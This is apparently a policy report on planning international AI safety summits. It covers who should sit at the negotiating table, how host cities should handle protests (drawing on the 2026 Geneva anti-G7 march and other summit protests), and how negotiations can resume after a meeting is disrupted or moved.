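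The suggested list of possible Track 1 members has 16 names: the United States, China, the EU, five of the EU's member states, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. That is about the size of a Green Room. The list includes no African or Latin American countries, although Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil and Chile all attended Bletchley. Switzerland is missing too, and since only Track 1 members could host, it could not have hosted the 2027 summit.

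The most serious objection is that excluded countries would live with rules they had no part in writing. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) argues that this is already happening, as frameworks drawn up by richer countries spread without most of the world taking part. Velasco and her co-authors admit that a selective group may look elitist, but they answer that a small group is more likely to reach concrete results, and that countries with fewer resources already take part in wider AI discussions, such as those at the UN.

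The second half of that answer is weak, because the UN's AI dialogue produces only a non-binding summary, which does not make up for a missing seat where governments negotiate limits. The first half is stronger, but it doesn't require these 16 members. Four more seats, filled by African, Latin American, Southeast Asian and Pacific governments on the Vienna model, would make a group of 20. Civil society also needs observers in Track 1 if companies have them. Two of the plan's co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, which would be an obvious candidate for a company seat.

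A small group also can't produce an agreement that its main members don't want. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the United States reportedly insisted that the declaration at the Paris summit, held a month after the plan appeared, mention neither existential risk nor the United Nations. Limiting the summit to 16 participants would not have changed the US position.

In a July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues wrote that the summits had grown and had hosts lined up until 2028, but still depended on each host's agenda and an improvised secretariat. They again argued for two tracks, saying that growing public engagement should not displace sustained work on frontier AI. The New Delhi summit, with its exhibition and huge crowds, makes that worry easier to understand than it was in 2025.

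### A US–China agreement first

The United States and China could negotiate as a group of two, agreeing on limits through the channel their presidents have set up and then inviting others to join. Unofficial meetings could help prepare for these talks. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes recurring dialogues between American and Chinese experts, who can explore ideas that their governments can't yet discuss in public.

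Other governments have good reason to fear that the two would write rules to protect their own companies' lead and call them safety measures. The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty supports this fear, but it also shows that other governments can change a draft written by two powers. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to an 18-nation disarmament committee in Geneva, with the article on inspections left blank. Governments without nuclear weapons then won changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Nearly every country eventually joined, but India considered the bargain unfair and never did, and the nuclear powers have been slow to keep their promise.

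Latecomers can therefore improve a text that two powers have drafted, as long as the powers want them to join. Some have leverage in AI because the hardware that trains the most capable models depends on Dutch machines and South Korean memory chips. Countries that only use the models have much less leverage, so the two powers should leave some articles open for them to negotiate, such as those on who staffs the inspections and who sees the results.

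### Universal talks at the United Nations

The World Internet Conference wants a framework centred on the UN, on the grounds that AI's risks cross borders and no country can escape them. Universal talks would include every government from the beginning, so nobody could call the result a rich countries' club.

Such talks are likely to produce a text too weak to constrain anyone if they require consensus, and one that the countries with the most capable systems ignore if they decide by vote. In 2017, for example, 122 governments voted at the UN for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

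Supporters can reply that companies would move their training to countries outside a narrow agreement, so the agreement would eventually need governments that nobody thought important at the start. This is a strong argument for universal membership, but a weaker one for having 193 governments write the first draft. The UN could receive a draft from a smaller group, give every government several months to propose amendments, and require the drafters to respond to each amendment before the text opens for signature.

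## Preparing for demonstrations at the venue

Some people will demonstrate outside a summit no matter how well its hosts have consulted, because they object to the forum itself, as the marchers against the G7 did. When hosts choose the town, the route and the rules inside the building months in advance, they determine much of what will happen on the day.

### The law of protest at a summit

Article 21 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, protects peaceful assembly. The fullest guide to what it requires is the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 37 (2020) on the right of peaceful assembly* (2020). The Committee is the group of experts that monitors the treaty. Its main points for a summit host are these:

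- Protesters should be able, as far as possible, to gather "within sight and sound of their target audience". Authorities can regulate time and place, but they have to justify each restriction and must not send people to a remote area where nobody will notice them.
- Authorities may ask for advance notice. If organisers fail to give it, that alone is no reason to break up the protest or arrest anyone.
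- Restrictions must not depend on the protesters' message.
- Violence by a few people does not remove the rights of the rest.
- Organisers should not generally have to pay for policing or cleaning.

The UN Human Rights Committee does not count pushing, shoving or blocking traffic as violence. A sit-down protest that keeps delegates out of a conference centre, as at the 1999 WTO meeting in Seattle, can therefore still be a peaceful assembly. As a rule, police may disperse such a protest only if the disruption is "serious and sustained". A host would do better to arrange a second entrance than to rely on police to clear a blocked one.

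These standards have limits. The Committee thinks that requiring permission undermines the right to assemble, but Geneva requires a permit. Swiss courts do not treat the Committee's view as binding, and the European Court of Human Rights accepts permit systems. China has signed the Covenant without ratifying it, and the United Arab Emirates has not joined. The Covenant also binds states, not the international organisations that often set the rules inside a venue.

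### The Geneva march of 14 June 2026

The best recent example is from Geneva, which will host the next AI summit. On 14 June, a coalition of some 60 organisations called No G7 marched through the city. The G7 leaders met from 15 to 17 June in Évian-les-Bains, a French town about 40 kilometres away.

Switzerland and France both prepared for much worse than they got. Donmez (2026), in *Thousands join anti-G7 march in Geneva under heavy security*, reports that the authorities expected up to 50,000 marchers. They mobilised more than 7,400 security personnel, including about 4,000 soldiers, and closed 25 of the canton's 35 border crossings with France. France deployed nearly 16,000 more personnel, including firefighters and border guards, according to Boursorama's *G7* (2026). Together, these personnel outnumbered the marchers counted by police, though they were also guarding against terrorism,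 sabotage and attacks from the air.

Reports of the crowd's size vary partly because they rely on counts from different times. The police counted 7,000 people when the march set off, and the South China Morning Post's *Thousands hold G7 protest in Geneva as world leaders prepare* (2026) used that figure. By evening the police estimated about 20,000, according to blue News' *Demonstration in Geneva against the G7 broken up after riots* (2026). The organisers' figure rose from 20,000 that evening to 30,000 the next day. A planner should use the later police figure, since 7,000 leaves out everyone who joined along the way.

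A spokesman for the canton estimated that the *black bloc*, militants who dress alike and wear masks so that police cannot tell them apart, had about 600 members, or 3% of 20,000. The police said in their review of the day, described in Blick's *La police cantonale genevoise défend son dispositif au No G7*, that the militants came from several countries and had hidden weapons and fireworks along the route. Militants broke bank windows, burned a Tesla and attacked the offices of the UN refugee agency. They also damaged the entrance of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, which runs large AI events. The ITU is close to the end of the outward route, and the other targets had little to do with AI, so the attack is poor evidence of hostility to AI governance.

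The summit opened on schedule the day after the march. Conseil d'Etat de Genève's *Le Conseil d'Etat tire un premier bilan des manifestations* (2026), the cantonal government's first assessment, says the damage was confined to the area around the route. The police called it relatively minor. During the 2003 G8 summit in Évian, rioters and looters did 5 to 6 million francs' worth of damage in the region.

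The canton's security minister, Carole-Anne Kast, gave the heavy police presence much of the credit. She said most of the damage in 2003 had happened the evening before the main march, when the police could not prevent it. The police presence probably helped, but the comparison with 2003 exaggerates its effect. The organisers put the 2003 march at more than 100,000 people, several times the size of this one, and the movement behind it has since weakened. This march also did not show whether the police could keep a summit open, because it took place a day before the summit and across the border from it, where the marchers could not block it.

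### City, resort or restrictive country

A remote site keeps crowds away from the leaders. Canada held the 2002 G8 summit at Kananaskis, a resort in the Rocky Mountains, and most protesters went to Calgary and Ottawa instead. In June 2010, Canada held a G8 summit in the small town of Huntsville with little trouble. The G20 summit began the next day in Toronto, where police made more than 1,100 arrests.

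Protesters who cannot reach a resort tend to go to the nearest large city, which may have had no say in the choice of venue. For Evian, that city was Geneva, across the border in Switzerland. Swiss and French authorities first met to plan on 14 October 2025, eight months before the leaders arrived, according to the Canton de Genève. Geneva then had to issue more than 25,000 passes so that essential workers, about half of them in health care, could cross the border more easily. franceinfo's *Le faste à la France, le néfaste à la Suisse* (2026) describes the irritation of residents and politicians at the burden of a summit hosted by France.

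Remote sites also make it hard to respect the principle of sight and sound. For the 2025 G7 summit, again at Kananaskis, Canada set aside protest areas in Calgary and Banff and arranged to show them on live video at the summit site. This gives protesters some visibility, but delegates can ignore a screen more easily than a crowd. The protesters who came closest to Évian in 2026 used boats. Blick's *Un groupe antifasciste français refoulé à la frontière du G7* reports that about twenty vessels with a hundred people on board sailed past the town to protest over Gaza, two days before the leaders met.

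Countries that restrict protest offer quieter meetings, which is one reason Doha suited WTO members in 2001, after the protests in Seattle. Several such countries have hosted UN climate conferences. Egypt, the host in 2022, set aside a protest area away from the conference centre in Sharm el-Sheikh and required people to register to use it, but hardly anyone did. In the weeks before the conference, Egyptian police arrested dozens of people over calls for demonstrations. The biggest protests took place inside the UN-run part of the venue, where Egyptian police had less control, but only people with badges could join them.

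The next two UN climate conferences, in Dubai and Baku, had no large street march either. Governments chose Antalya, Turkey, for the 2026 conference. Turkish law in principle requires only 48 hours' notice of a demonstration, but provincial governors can ban one and often do. An organiser comparing hosts should therefore look at both each country's law and its recent treatment of protests.

The case for holding a summit somewhere that restricts protest is strongest when a deal is nearly finished and ministers have only a few days, because losing a day to a blockade might sink an agreement that would prevent great harm. But moving the meeting protects against only one of the ways to stop an agreement, and it lets a legislator who dislikes the treaty say that its negotiators hid from the public.

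Local people suffer most when a host suppresses protest. An Egyptian who calls for a march may go to prison, whereas a foreign campaigner may only lose her badge. A host that silences its own critics also weakens any claim that the summit listened to the people affected.

For AI safety negotiations, the sensible compromise is to hold technical and ministerial meetings in different places. Technical experts discussing secret test results can meet in a secure, dull place where few people will want to march. Ministers should make decisions in a city where people can demonstrate lawfully. Before choosing that city, the other governments should get a written promise from the host that it will allow protest near the venue and will not punish its own citizens for taking part.

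### The route and the talks about it

In Geneva, the organisers applied early and got their answer late. The chronology is in Cour de justice de Genève's *ATA/573/2026* (2026), the cantonal court's ruling on their appeal:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | A feminist group applies to march on 14 June; it later adds the No G7 coalition's demands |
| 17 February 2026 | First meeting with the canton |
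| 13 May | Second meeting |
| 20 May | The government allows a march on the right bank only |
| 27 May | It sets the exact route |
| 9 June | The court rejects the appeal |
| 14 June | The march |

The coalition wanted to cross the Mont-Blanc bridge to the left bank, where Geneva's wealth and political institutions are concentrated. The government refused, saying that police could not easily intervene on the bridge and that people jumping or marching in step might damage it. It also feared that militants would break away towards the shopping streets on the far side. The coalition replied that other large processions used the bridge and that narrower streets would be more dangerous.

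The court found the government's reasons convincing. It noted that the right bank also has symbolic places, including the square in front of the UN, and that the right to demonstrate does not let protesters freely choose every street. This seems reasonable, because leaders in Évian could not have seen a march in Geneva anyway, so the bridge mattered less than the entrance of a summit would.

The way the canton made the decision is harder to defend. Nobody kept minutes of the meetings, and the police assessment behind the decision was classified. The coalition said it would have dropped its demand if anyone had shown it concrete evidence of the danger. The court thought the government's written reasons were sufficient, so it did not order the government to disclose more. The coalition had 30 days to appeal the ruling to Switzerland's highest court, but the march was five days away. The Human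 Rights Committee wants restrictions announced early enough to be challenged in court, and the coalition had time for only one challenge before the march.

The government defended waiting by saying that the threat kept changing and that in the three previous years permits for marches on 14 June had come only two days beforehand. It was also under political pressure. According to the coalition, right-wing parties planned an urgent bill to ban every political demonstration from 10 to 19 June. The government instead banned new demonstrations from 12 to 17 June, with exceptions for this march and for anything authorised by 3 June. It counted more than 50 other authorised events, but the ban still left little room for spontaneous protest, which the Committee says deserves equal protection.

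The talks became more useful once they turned to details. The official route passed the closed bridge, which the canton planned to guard with water cannon. Françoise Nyffeler, who was legally responsible for the march, warned that the sight of them would provoke a confrontation. La Télé's *G7* (2026) reports that the two sides then discussed turning off earlier, along the Rue des Alpes, and that the march took that street on the day. Nyffeler still thought it absurd to send the crowd past shops and parked cars when it could have walked beside the lake. Some of those shops had their windows broken, but her preferred route might have seen just as much damage because the left bank also has many financial institutions.

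Planning should start with a map of the fixed obstacles, and protest organisers should have a named police officer with authority to change the others. The Committee recommends contact between organisers and police before and during a protest, but organisers may refuse it. Those who meet with police should get written notes after each meeting. If part of the threat assessment is secret, a judge can read it and confirm that it supports the restriction.

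### A place for the counter-summit

A counter-summit is a conference that opponents hold at the same time as the official summit. It gives them somewhere to talk, eat and sleep, and offers people who came a long way an alternative to confronting the police.

In 2003 the authorities requisitioned land near Évian for a counter-summit. In 2026 the local French authority authorised one in Annemasse, a border town next to Geneva, on condition that the activists met every security requirement. Blick's *Les No G7 français renoncent à organiser un contre-sommet* reports that the activists gave up, calling the demands unrealistic. They had wanted requisitioned land again and a second site in Switzerland to spread the crowd, but got neither. The Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets (2026), in *Сюрприз в Верхней Савойе*, reports at second hand that France had refused a counter-summit in the town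 of Thonon and offered a site in an industrial area far from transport hubs.

Geneva's government told the court that the cancellation in France had increased the pressure on the march in Geneva, because people who would have gone to Annemasse might now join it. A strict condition in France thus created more work for the police in Geneva.

The coalition asked to use a central park in Geneva for two days, with concerts, stalls and up to 10,000 people at the busiest time. The canton and the city refused, citing damage to the grass, preparations for a music festival and a shortage of staff. The coalition moved its programme indoors to the Usine, a cultural centre, where by its own count up to 600 people attended the debates. On the eve of the march, the coalition said the authorities had not answered its question about campsites.

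Swiss police turned back former members of a dissolved French antifascist group who were due to lead a round table. The coalition says the reasons included an alleged intention to commit violence. The police report 11 entry bans and about forty people sent back to France across the whole operation. The Committee treats travel to a protest as part of the right of peaceful assembly, so officials need evidence about each person they turn back, and membership of a radical group is weak evidence on its own.

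### Protest inside the venue

Security staff removed the Youth Congress members who chanted at the New Delhi AI summit, and police then detained them. The summit was open to the public, so the organisers could hardly have kept out everyone with a grievance. Removing the protesters was reasonable because a speaker has a right to be heard, but a brief, peaceful interruption does not justify a criminal case. Losing a badge is enough punishment, and a prosecution prolongs news coverage of the protest.

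Article 21 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also covers indoor assemblies. Organisers can still protect a meeting from noise, provided people know the rules before they travel. The WTO did not give that notice at its 2026 conference in Yaoundé, where it banned silent signs overnight.

The UN climate secretariat has the most experience with demonstrations at summit venues. Accredited observers ask it for permission to hold an "action", and it gives them a time and a place inside the venue. This allows some protest even where the host country would not, but the secretariat also controls the wording. At the 2023 conference in Dubai, campaigners complained that they could not display national flags or criticise countries by name. In Madrid in 2019, security staff pushed about 200 observers out of the building after an unauthorised protest and kept them out for the rest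 of the day. Many had only been standing there, and campaigners spent the next day discussing the expulsion instead of the climate.

An AI summit could manage with simpler rules:

- Silent signs and printed clothing are allowed everywhere except in rooms where governments are negotiating.
- Groups can book a visible space near the main hall for noisier protests, at an hour's notice.
- Organisers check wording only for threats and incitement, and people may name governments and companies.
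- Someone who interrupts a speaker gets a warning, then loses the badge for the day. The rest of the organisation keeps its badges.
- A person who did not make the decision hears appeals the same evening.

### Force, and people held until dawn

When police lose control of a summit protest, they often end up punishing people who did nothing violent. Courts and inquiries then take years to resolve these cases.

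| Meeting | What police did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| G8, Genoa, 2001 | Shot dead Carlo Giuliani, aged 23; beat people who were spending the night in a school; abused detainees in a barracks | The European Court of Human Rights found torture at the school (2015) and the barracks (2017), but no violation in the shooting (2011) |
| Climate conference, Copenhagen, 2009 | Arrested 968 people at one march | Danish courts found the mass arrests unlawful and awarded compensation |
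| G20, Toronto, 2010 | Arrested more than 1,100 people, most of whom were never charged | A disciplinary tribunal convicted a senior officer in 2015; the police agreed to pay C$16.5 million in 2020 |
| G7 march, Geneva, 2026 | Surrounded hundreds of people, some until about 6 a.m. | The canton has approved the first two hours; the rest is under review |

In Genoa, Giuliani was attacking a police vehicle when an officer inside it fired. The police raided the school the next night, after the main protests had ended. Officers planted two petrol bombs in the building to justify the raid, and in 2012 Italy's highest court upheld convictions of senior police for falsifying evidence. The leaders completed their summit, but people remember Genoa more for the violence than for anything the leaders agreed.

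Toronto shows how a designated protest zone can fail. Officials had told people to demonstrate at Queen's Park, north of the security fence. After militants smashed shop windows elsewhere on the Saturday, police cleared the park and arrested people there. On the Sunday, police surrounded several hundred people at a junction and kept them there for hours in heavy rain. This happened despite a planned security budget of about C$930 million for the two Canadian summits.

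The Committee accepts *kettling*, or surrounding a crowd so that nobody can leave, only to deal with actual or imminent violence from the people inside. Police must try to contain only those linked to the violence, for as short a time as possible, and targeted arrests are often better. The Committee considers indiscriminate mass arrests unlawful. Police may use tear gas only as a last resort, after giving a spoken warning and a chance to leave.

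In Geneva, the police say they began using force at 17:35 after warnings by megaphone, and they dissolved the march at about 18:20, roughly four hours before its permit expired. At 19:21 they began to surround a park where peaceful marchers had mixed with militants. *Manifestation du 14 juin 2026* (Département des institutions et du numérique, 2026), published by the department responsible for the police, finds the cordon lawful until 21:29 because people could still leave through a skatepark. After that nobody could leave freely, and the department has not yet decided whether holding people there was legal.

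The police checked the identities of 549 people, took 28 to a station and provisionally arrested three. Swissinfo reports that the coalition complained the operation lasted almost ten hours. *No G7 toujours sans réponses* (Pineiro, 2026) reports that the coalition sees the operation as a way to intimidate people and collect data on them. The police say they let minors and vulnerable people go first and will destroy the data of those who do not face proceedings.

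The first phase was probably defensible, given the fireworks and paving stones, but the second is very hard to reconcile with the Committee's minimum-time rule. Ten desks spending three minutes on each person could check the identities of 549 people in less than three hours, so the checks need not take all night. If most of those people are peaceful, having enough desks is as important as having water cannon.

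Kast said the next day that the operation had been "close to perfection". Amnesty International said the policing had seriously harmed the right to protest. Both views had some basis, since the city centre suffered little damage but hundreds of people were held overnight. Most of the complaints are still open. Blick's *Nasse du 14 juin à Genève* describes one from a 28-year-old man with a broken hand and a head injury, whom plain-clothes officers beat in the street after midnight. The police complaints body is investigating. By September there were 226 proceedings over police conduct, and in November the coalition said they had stalled.

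The Committee expects a prompt public report on every use of force. Before the summit, a host should appoint an independent reviewer with access to radio records and video, and set a date for the findings. It should also invite outside observers to watch the police and protect their right to stay after an order to disperse.

### Getting demands to delegates

Protesters usually want people inside the venue to hear them. The 2025 climate conference in Belém, Brazil, was the first in four years with a large street march, which drew tens of thousands of people. Protesters also targeted the venue itself twice. On 11 November, dozens of protesters, many of them Indigenous, forced their way past security into the venue, and two guards suffered minor injuries. Three days later, members of the Munduruku people blocked the main entrance for several hours to protest against projects on their land.

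The conference president, André Corrêa do Lago, went out to talk to the protesters. They agreed to move, and he and two ministers met them at greater length. Delegates used a side door in the meantime, and the negotiations continued. The UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, had already complained to Brazil about security after the first incident, and the government sent reinforcements. A few days later it recognised ten Indigenous territories, including one of the Munduruku's. Those claims had been under way for years, so the protest can at most have affected the timing.

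Corrêa do Lago cleared an entrance without force by meeting the Munduruku protesters who were blocking it, and the conference lost very little. But the meeting rewarded the blockade, and other groups will have noticed. An organiser can avoid this by offering meetings beforehand to groups that have not blocked anything.

Geneva has a modest precedent. When one or two thousand marchers wanted to reach the Russian and American missions, the canton proposed that the crowd stop at the square in front of the UN while a delegation went on (Cour de justice de Genève, 2026). A summit could do the same at its own entrance. A minister or the chair of the negotiations would receive, say, eight representatives on the evening before the opening. The secretariat would send their demands to every delegation that night, and the hosts would publish a reply within a month. Governments would not have to agree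 to the demands, and groups that want no contact could still march.

### What to expect in June 2027

The AI summit opens in Geneva on a Monday, so Sunday 20 June is the obvious day for a march. On current numbers, groups concerned mainly with AI might bring fewer than a thousand people. A wider coalition could bring far more, especially if heads of state and the chiefs of large technology companies attend. These are rough guesses:

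| Crowd | What would bring it | What the canton should prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | AI groups on their own | A square within hearing of the entrance, a few liaison officers, traffic police |
| About 5,000 | Unions, climate groups and opponents of data centres join | A march route, a park, first aid, a second entrance for delegates |
| 20,000 or more | A coalition like No G7 calls on people from abroad | Police from other cantons, campsites, desks for quick identity checks |

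Planning only for the largest crowd would be a mistake, because if a few hundred PauseAI supporters arrive to find thousands of police and boarded-up shops, news coverage will focus on the security operation. The canton could instead prepare for the smallest crowd and set dates in April and May for deciding whether to call reinforcements.

Unlike in 2026, the protesters' target will be in the city, so the argument for letting people gather near the entrance is much stronger than the argument for crossing the bridge was. The canton should publish the security perimeter in February and decide on the route by mid-April, which leaves two months for appeals. It should also offer a site for a counter-summit early, because Geneva's music festival usually takes place on the weekend nearest 21 June and will need the parks again. The ITU and the other UN agencies around the Place des Nations need protection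 if a march passes them, but a row of stewards and some boarding would be more proportionate than closing the square.

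## Continuing the talks when a meeting is disrupted or abandoned

A host can prepare well for demonstrations and still have to give up the meeting. *Chile's cancellation of COP25 highlights the social justice dimension of climate change* (Lobos Alva, 2019) reports that President Sebastián Piñera announced on 30 October 2019 that Chile would no longer host either the APEC summit or the UN climate conference, amid protests over inequality and the cost of living. The climate conference moved to Madrid, but the APEC leaders did not meet that year. The United States and China had hoped to sign a trade deal at the APEC summit. Their negotiators kept working, and the two governments signed it in Washington in January 2020, about two months later than planned.

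A negotiation can survive the loss of a meeting if four things exist apart from the meeting:

- **Permanent delegations.** Most WTO members keep officials in Geneva who can resume talking the following week. Governments without such staff have to follow the talks from a distance.
- **A chair with a mandate.** Someone must have authority to call the next meeting and to revise the draft before it.
- **A text to resume from.** When climate talks in The Hague broke down in November 2000, their president, Jan Pronk, suspended the session instead of closing it. Delegates took up the same agenda in Bonn the next July and reached agreement, although the United States had rejected the Kyoto Protocol in the meantime.
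- **Deadlines that do not depend on one summit.** If the only deadline is the closing ceremony, cancelling the ceremony removes the pressure to agree.

A chair's mandate is hard to put in writing. *Chairing a WTO Negotiation* (Odell, 2005) reports that WTO members give their chairs only a limited role in resolving deadlocks. *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?* (Walker and Biedenkopf, 2020) finds that climate negotiators let a chair go further if they trust the chair's competence and good faith. Replacing the chair after every failed meeting loses that trust, though it makes sense when delegations blame the chair for the failure.

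### From Seattle to Doha

The Seattle conference left no plan for resuming, but the WTO's members were already committed to some further talks. Agreements they had signed in 1994 required new negotiations on agriculture and services to start by 2000. The recovery then took almost two years:

1. On 17 December 1999, two weeks after Seattle, the chairman of the General Council asked members for restraint towards developing countries whose extra time to comply with some WTO rules was running out.
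2. The farm and services talks began on 1 January 2000. In February, as WTO's *Trade negotiations begin on agriculture and services, Moore reports on post-Seattle consultations* (2000) describes, members agreed to hold them in special sessions of existing committees, right after or before the regular meetings. They needed no new body and no summit.
3. The director-general, Mike Moore, consulted members on "confidence-building" measures: better market access for the poorest countries, more money for technical help, extra time to comply, and fuller participation in decisions.
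4. In May the General Council set up a process to review the difficulties developing countries had in carrying out existing agreements. It also settled a quarrel over who would chair the farm talks. The EU and Japan had objected to a Brazilian, so members chose a Peruvian.
5. By March 2001, 125 of the 140 members had put their names to 44 farm proposals, according to WTO's *Annual Report 2001* (2001).
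6. In the autumn Stuart Harbinson, the new General Council chairman, wrote a draft declaration without brackets.
7. Ministers met in Doha, Qatar, from 9 November 2001 and launched a new round on the 14th, a day late.

Much of this was procedural. Moore himself said in May 2000 that the show was back on the road "in a very modest way" (Raghavan, 2000, *Show back on road, but in very modest way*). In the General Council, Pakistan warned members not to pretend they were solving the problem of exclusive meetings. The 44 proposals show activity but not agreement. The WTO considered the farm talks on schedule, whereas Moon describes them as stalled by 2001.

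Murphy (2001), in *The Doha Ministerial*, is scathing about the substance of the Geneva talks but says developing countries used the time after Seattle to refine their positions and coordinate through regional groups. They arrived in Doha better able to bargain than they had been in Seattle.

### Why ministers agreed in Doha

The site kept protesters away from the delegates. Murphy, who worked for an American farm policy institute, reports that accreditation closed early, each NGO could send only one person, and nobody demonstrated in the streets. No blockade delayed the ministers, and they could extend the talks by 24 hours. But Cooper and Winestock (2001), in *In New Climate, Concessions On Tariffs, Drug Patents*, report that some 25,000 people marched against the talks in New Delhi, and that India was the last country to hold out.

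Governments also offered more than they had in Seattle. The United States and Europe accepted a declaration that put poor countries' access to medicines ahead of drug companies' patents. Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Doha* (2002) calls this a major political victory for developing countries, but is less optimistic about the other results. The US agreed to negotiate over its anti-dumping rules, and the EU accepted a reference to phasing out farm export subsidies. A working group on labour standards, which had caused much anger in Seattle, was no longer on offer.

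The mood after the attacks of 11 September also helped the talks. Cooper and Winestock write that American and European negotiators went further than anyone expected in order to keep poorer countries on their side in the war on terrorism. Lacey (2013), in *Life after Doha*, adds that fear of a recession made a new round look like a way to steady the world economy. The mood cannot explain everything, because the WTO's annual report had already noted rising interest in a round, and an economic slowdown, early in 2001.

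The concessions probably mattered most, since they addressed disputes that were still unresolved on the last afternoon in Seattle, and the mood helps to explain why Washington made them. The next ministerial conference, held in 2003 in the hotel zone of Cancún, Mexico, offers a rough check on how much the site mattered. Police barriers kept marchers several miles from the delegates, but the conference still collapsed.

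### The round that never finished

Harbinson's draft had no brackets, but the disagreements remained. Developing countries complained that it left out their views. According to a report reposted by IATP, he defended the text on 31 October and declined to hold more consultations before Doha because he saw little prospect of agreement.

The worst ambiguity concerned possible new rules on investment, competition and two other subjects. Under the declaration, negotiations on them would follow the next conference, on the basis of a decision by "explicit consensus". To win India's support, the conference chairman said aloud that negotiations could not start without that consensus. The EU still thought the negotiations were assured, but many developing countries thought they could veto them.

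They used it in Cancún. Lacey describes how anger over American cotton subsidies, which hurt African farmers, hardened resistance to the new subjects until the chairman ended the meeting. Governments revived the round in July 2004 by dropping three of the four subjects. It broke down again in July 2008, when the US rejected demands by India and others for a special right to protect their farmers against import surges. Costantini (2009) reports in *A Lost Decade for the WTO?* that organisers limited the 2009 conference to "housekeeping". Ministers later agreed on a few parts of the round, including customs procedures in 2013. Fefer (2016) explains in *The WTO Nairobi Ministerial* that at the 2015 Nairobi conference they could not agree to endorse the round's continuation.

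James (2019), a campaigner against the WTO, says its supporters got developing countries to agree to the round only by promising to put development first, and then did not deliver. Lacey, who is not a campaigner, also finds the promises to poor countries vague. He argues that launching a round that fails can be as disastrous as not launching one, and harder to recover from. This is hard to prove from one case, but it is still a good reason not to announce a grand AI treaty just to make up for the embarrassment of a failed summit.

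The WTO's more recent troubles show that follow-up procedures can do little on their own. When the March 2026 conference in Yaoundé failed, its chair scheduled further work in Geneva, with progress reports every July and December until the end of 2027 and at least one review before ministers meet in Saudi Arabia in 2028 (Geneva Watch, 2026). On 1 October the director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, called the pace since Yaoundé "relatively modest". Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026) considers that an understatement and finds no real progress in any official WTO negotiation for at least two years.

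The WTO members' ban on customs duties for digital trade was due to expire at the Yaoundé conference or on 31 March, whichever came first, according to the chair's statement. Ministers came close to extending it but ran out of time. To avoid this problem, temporary commitments should continue automatically until a resumed meeting can decide on them.

### Thirty-three days to Madrid

The UN climate conference had already lost one host when Brazil withdrew in 2018. Chile took over and then withdrew too, leaving very little time:

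| Date in 2019 | Event | Days left |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October | Chile withdraws | 33 |
| 31 October | Spain offers Madrid | 32 |
| 1 November | The UN confirms the move | 31 |
| 2 December | The conference opens | 0 |

The talks could move because little except the venue had to change. Chile's environment minister, Carolina Schmidt, remained president of the conference (Mathiesen and Farand, 2019, *Madrid to host Cop25 climate talks in December after Chile withdraws*). The UN secretariat in Bonn already had the agenda, the documents and the list of accredited organisations.

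Thirty-one days was not enough for many participants. Spanish consulates normally take up to 15 days to process a visa, so anyone who needed one had to apply by about 16 November. That left them roughly two weeks to get an appointment, rebook flights and find a room. Tosi Mpanu Mpanu, a negotiator for the Democratic Republic of Congo, welcomed Spain's offer, but delegates from Africa and Asia faced a visa problem that most Europeans did not.

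Latin Americans who had planned around Santiago lost the most. Heinrich Böll Foundation's *A Process on the Brink of Collapse Confronts a World* (2019) reports that hundreds of civil society organisations, along with small states, faced new barriers. Andrea Carmen of the International Indian Treaty Council told Cultural Survival that many Indigenous people from the region would be unable to reach Madrid. They also lost a pavilion planned outside the official venue, where people without badges could have met. La Ruta del Clima's *Statement for the UNFCCC, COP25 and the Government of Spain* asked for refunds, free flight changes and faster visas, and for the official conference to take account of the Peoples' Summit, which stayed in Santiago.

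About 27,000 people still attended, so the total does not show who was missing. The move did not prevent protest. A march in Madrid on 6 December drew 15,000 people by the police count and 500,000 by the organisers', although one person interviewed for Landscapes news' *COP 25 moves to Spain* had expected no significant demonstrations there.

The conference ran two days over and failed to settle the rules for international carbon markets. Governments had also failed to agree on them a year earlier, so the move probably didn't cause the failure. Carmen would have preferred to wait, or to move elsewhere in South or Central America. That would have been fairer, and a few months' delay would have done little harm to the carbon market talks. But a delay is risky when a treaty is about to expire or a key government is about to change.

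### Moving online

The World Bank had planned a conference on development economics in Barcelona for 25–27 June 2001. It cancelled the meeting in May because it expected disruptive protests, and held the discussions online instead. Thousands of people marched in Barcelona anyway, and some clashed with the police. The economists could present their papers online, but they had no text to negotiate, so the case provides little evidence about whether diplomats could negotiate that way.

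During the pandemic, climate negotiators met online for three weeks in June 2021. They exchanged views and produced informal notes, but left formal decisions for an in-person meeting. In November 2021 the WTO postponed a ministerial conference four days before it was due to open, because new travel restrictions would have kept some delegations away. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, said many members thought virtual meetings unsuitable for complex bargaining on sensitive subjects. Delegations kept working in Geneva, and in June 2022 their ministers agreed to limit fishing subsidies.

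Online meetings save the cost of flights, hotels and visas, a large saving for a small charity or a poor country's ministry. But they create new inequalities. A session that starts at 2 p.m. in Geneva in June starts at 8 a.m. in Washington, 8 p.m. in Beijing and midnight in Wellington, and poor connections cut some delegates off mid-sentence. Delegates also can't take a colleague aside in the corridor to test a compromise, or be sure who else is listening.

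In AI safety negotiations, online sessions would suit progress reports, observer statements and a first reading of technical wording. Delegates should trade concessions in person, and inspectors should never show secret test results over an ordinary video link.

### When someone walks out

A chair facing a walkout needs to know whether the agreement would still work without the people who left. In November 1983 Soviet negotiators left talks with the United States on medium-range nuclear missiles, after American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe. A treaty between the two countries was impossible without them, so the bargaining stopped. Talks resumed in March 1985 on a wider agenda that also covered long-range and space weapons, and the two countries signed the missile treaty in December 1987. If the United States or China left AI safety negotiations, the others should likewise stop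 bargaining over the final limits. They could continue technical work for negotiators to use if the talks resumed.

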